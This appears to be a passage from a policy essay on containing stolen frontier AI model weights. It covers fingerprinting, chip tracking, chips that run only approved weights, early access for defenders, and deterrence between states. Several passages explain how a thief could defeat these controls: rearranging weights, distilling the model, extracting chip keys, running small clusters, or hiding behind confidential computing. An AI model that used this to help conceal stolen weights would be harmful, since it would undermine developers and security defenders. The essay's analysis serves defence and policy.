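| Chip tracking | Reverse engineering and large-scale misuse | A thief who needs only a few chips |
| Chips that run only authorised weights | All four pathways, in principle | Anyone with older or unrestricted chips |
| Early access for defenders | Misuse for hacking | A thief who wants the model for biology or AI research |

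### Fingerprints and removal

A developer that has planted a fingerprint in its model, such as unusual answers to secret prompts, can test a suspect model for it even through a website that sells access to that model. If the developer has a copy of the suspect model's weights, it can compare them directly with its own. This can work even after ordinary retraining, which usually leaves most weights close to their original values. A thief can hide the similarity by rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, though an expert may be able to undo this.

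A developer always has the original weights to compare with a leaked copy, whereas nuclear investigators often had no sample from the factory to compare with what the police had seized. The developer could also put a slightly different fingerprint in the copies at each data centre, so that it could tell which site a leaked file came from.

The reliability of planted answers depends on how many there are and how many matches the developer requires. The table assumes that retraining has a 50% chance of removing each planted answer, and that an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the expected answer to any one prompt.

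| Planted answers | Matches required | Chance of recognising a retrained copy | False alarms per million unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5% | Practically none |
| 10 | 3 | 95% | About 110 |
| 20 | 5 | 99% | One or two |

With enough prompts, a developer can recognise most retrained copies and avoid false accusations. The calculation assumes the planted answers are independent, but a thief who knew how the developer had planted them might remove them all at once. Distilling the model into a new one would probably remove most of them too. Some developers instead mark the model's output by slightly favouring certain words. If the serving software does this, the mark disappears when the thief uses different software.

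Fingerprints would help hosting sites remove stolen models. A frontier model would be easier to screen for than LLaMA was, because few uploads are as large. A site could hold back any new model above, say, 400 gigabytes until it had tried the secret prompts on it. An hour's test on two servers would cost only $48. The developer would have to trust the site with some of the prompts, or run the test itself.

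Removing stolen weights from hosting sites would not stop torrents or private sales. Removal is most useful in the first hours, before many people have a complete copy, so a developer needs contacts and legal papers ready in advance. After LLaMA leaked, Meta took 17 days to send GitHub a takedown notice.

### Controls on chips

Cloud companies can check who their customers are and what they plan to do with the chips. This would hinder a criminal group or a model that tries to rent servers. But sixteen chips are an ordinary order. Suppose 10,000 customers rent at least that many and one of them runs a stolen model. A check that catches the thief 90% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce about 100 false alarms. Determined customers also get around identity checks, as the distillers did with their fraudulent accounts at Anthropic.

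Cloud companies could look for stolen models on their servers instead of relying on paperwork. But confidential computing, which developers want to protect their weights, hides a customer's data from the company that owns the servers, so a thief could use it to hide a stolen model. Governments that pay for this technology could require the chip to report which model it is running, at least for very large models.

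Chip tracking targets thieves who own their hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe two methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which would need no new technology. Alternatively, a chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Tampering with the connection can delay the reply but not speed it up. The method fails if a thief extracts the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

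Tracking would have to be extremely thorough to stop a thief from running a single copy. If 0.1% of ten million chips went missing, those 10,000 chips could run 625 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 16 chips per copy. Scher says that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading open-weight models needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. A thief with 16 chips would be nearly as hard to find. Tracking is more useful against a rival that needs thousands of chips to train new models, unless that rival makes its own chips.

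Special hardware could control the weights more directly. Under one proposal, the developer encrypts the weights and stores the key inside tamper-resistant chips, so a thief who copies the file gets only scrambled data. This comes closest to blending down uranium, because it makes the stolen material useless without equipment the thief lacks. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a hardware module of this kind eighth in importance. The encryption would not help if the thief copied the weights before they were encrypted or extracted the key.

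Another proposal is to make chips that run only models on an approved list. The chip could calculate a short code from the weights and compare it with the list. Retraining changes the code, so everyone who adapted an open-weight model would need a new approval. Millions of existing chips also lack this restriction. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of add-on security processor for existing chips in under two years, but a thief is unlikely to install it. Scher's list of proposals puts the most promising first, and approved-model chips come last among its five ways to check what declared chips are doing.

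### Early access for defenders

Defenders can fix software flaws without knowing who has the stolen model or where it is. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already give selected organisations early access to strong models for this purpose. After a theft, a developer could extend the same access to hospitals, water companies and the maintainers of widely used software. Rosen and Covino say that early access works only if the people who learn of a flaw can quickly tell those who have to fix it. They propose making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates American spy agencies, the central point for information about AI risks.

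This works even against a state with its own chips, which escapes most of the other measures. It works much less well for people who are slow to install updates, such as the iPhone owners hit by the Coruna toolkit. It also does little against biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to make than a software patch.

Prompt reporting matters most here. If a developer waits fifteen days to tell anyone about the theft, the thief can spend that time looking for flaws, while most defenders don't have the model and don't know they need to hurry.

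### Deterring and bargaining with rival states

Because the technical measures work so poorly against states, some experts prefer deterrence. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important of its proposals, ahead of sharing information about incidents. Incident sharing was among the top six proposals for cost-effectiveness, but the deterrence strategy was not. Employees of a company that sells security tests and audits helped write the agenda, as it discloses, but neither proposal would obviously favour that company.

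American policy on distillation shows what deterrence might involve. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require the government to identify foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models, name them publicly and consider sanctions. Just Security argues that the president should be free to decide whether to impose them, because the threat of sanctions is useful in bargaining. The same approach to stolen weights would work best against companies that do business abroad, since a spy agency has little to lose from a trade ban. The victim may also never be able to prove who took the weights.

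Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, see more room for agreement about theft by terrorists and small outlaw states, because even rival governments have reason to keep dangerous AI away from them. The paper recommends tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of the most capable models, and requiring AI companies to screen for malicious use. It compares these measures with existing controls on uranium, chemical ingredients and orders for DNA.

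The United States and China do have a shared interest, since a gang with a stolen American model could attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. But the paper also expects states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by spying on rival projects and threatening to sabotage them. This would make cooperation harder, because a spy with enough access to sabotage a model may also be able to copy it. Each country would have to tolerate, or at least expect, the kind of intrusion that leads to theft.

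A modest agreement between the United States and China could avoid that problem by covering only weights that criminals hold or someone has published. Each government could warn the other about such a theft, tell its hosting companies to remove the files, and pursue anyone selling access to the model. Neither would have to admit to its own espionage. But the agreement would not cover cases where a state steals a model and then loses control of it, when a warning would be most valuable and the state would have the most reason to stay silent.

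The G20, which includes both the United States and China, is a possible forum. On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The disclosure rules would be a good place for a shared definition of weight theft, ideally one that, like the European code's, applies even if no one is injured.

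### Verification, open releases and the costs of restriction

Inspectors could not verify that a government has no stolen weights, because the file fits on a hard drive. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but Scher notes that no country has ever used this right. Even an inspector who reached the right building would need to know which disk to open and have the password.

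Governments could verify some other promises more easily. Anyone can see whether a country's hosting sites have removed a model, and a developer can test whether a suspicious service is still selling access to it. Insiders are probably the best source on secret state projects. Scher suggests copying an American financial regulator's programme that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and perhaps offering informants and their families asylum. They might also expose an engineer who, like Khan, planned to sell what the state had stolen.

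China's open-weight releases also limit what containment can achieve. If Moonshot or Z.ai will publish a comparable model in three months, containing a stolen one delays access to its abilities by only three months. Meserole points out that when a developer distils an American model and publishes the result, criminals get many of the original's abilities without its safeguards, much as they would after a leak. China benefits from these releases and has little reason to stop them for the sake of American security.

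An agreement could be useful without stopping developers from publishing model weights. It could ask developers everywhere to test each model before publishing it and to hold back the rare one that is far better at attacking computer systems than any model already freely available. The British and American institutes set some precedent for such testing when they tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. A developer that ignored the results would still weaken the agreement, and it is not clear who could stop that developer.

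Some critics think restrictions make AI less safe. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions push people towards providers with less oversight. Outside researchers also find it easier to study a model whose weights they can inspect. Anthropic has acknowledged that making distillation harder makes theft more attractive. Brundage wants much stronger protection for some weights, but he also values open releases and does not want to restrict access to every AI system.

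The criticism is weak against fingerprints, prompt reporting or early access for defenders, which take nothing away from people who use models legally. It is stronger against customer checks, which could burden small companies and researchers while a spy agency avoids them by using its own chips. It is strongest against chips that run only approved models. Whoever controlled the list of approved models would have power over every AI developer and researcher who needed the chips, including people who wanted to test whether those models were safe.
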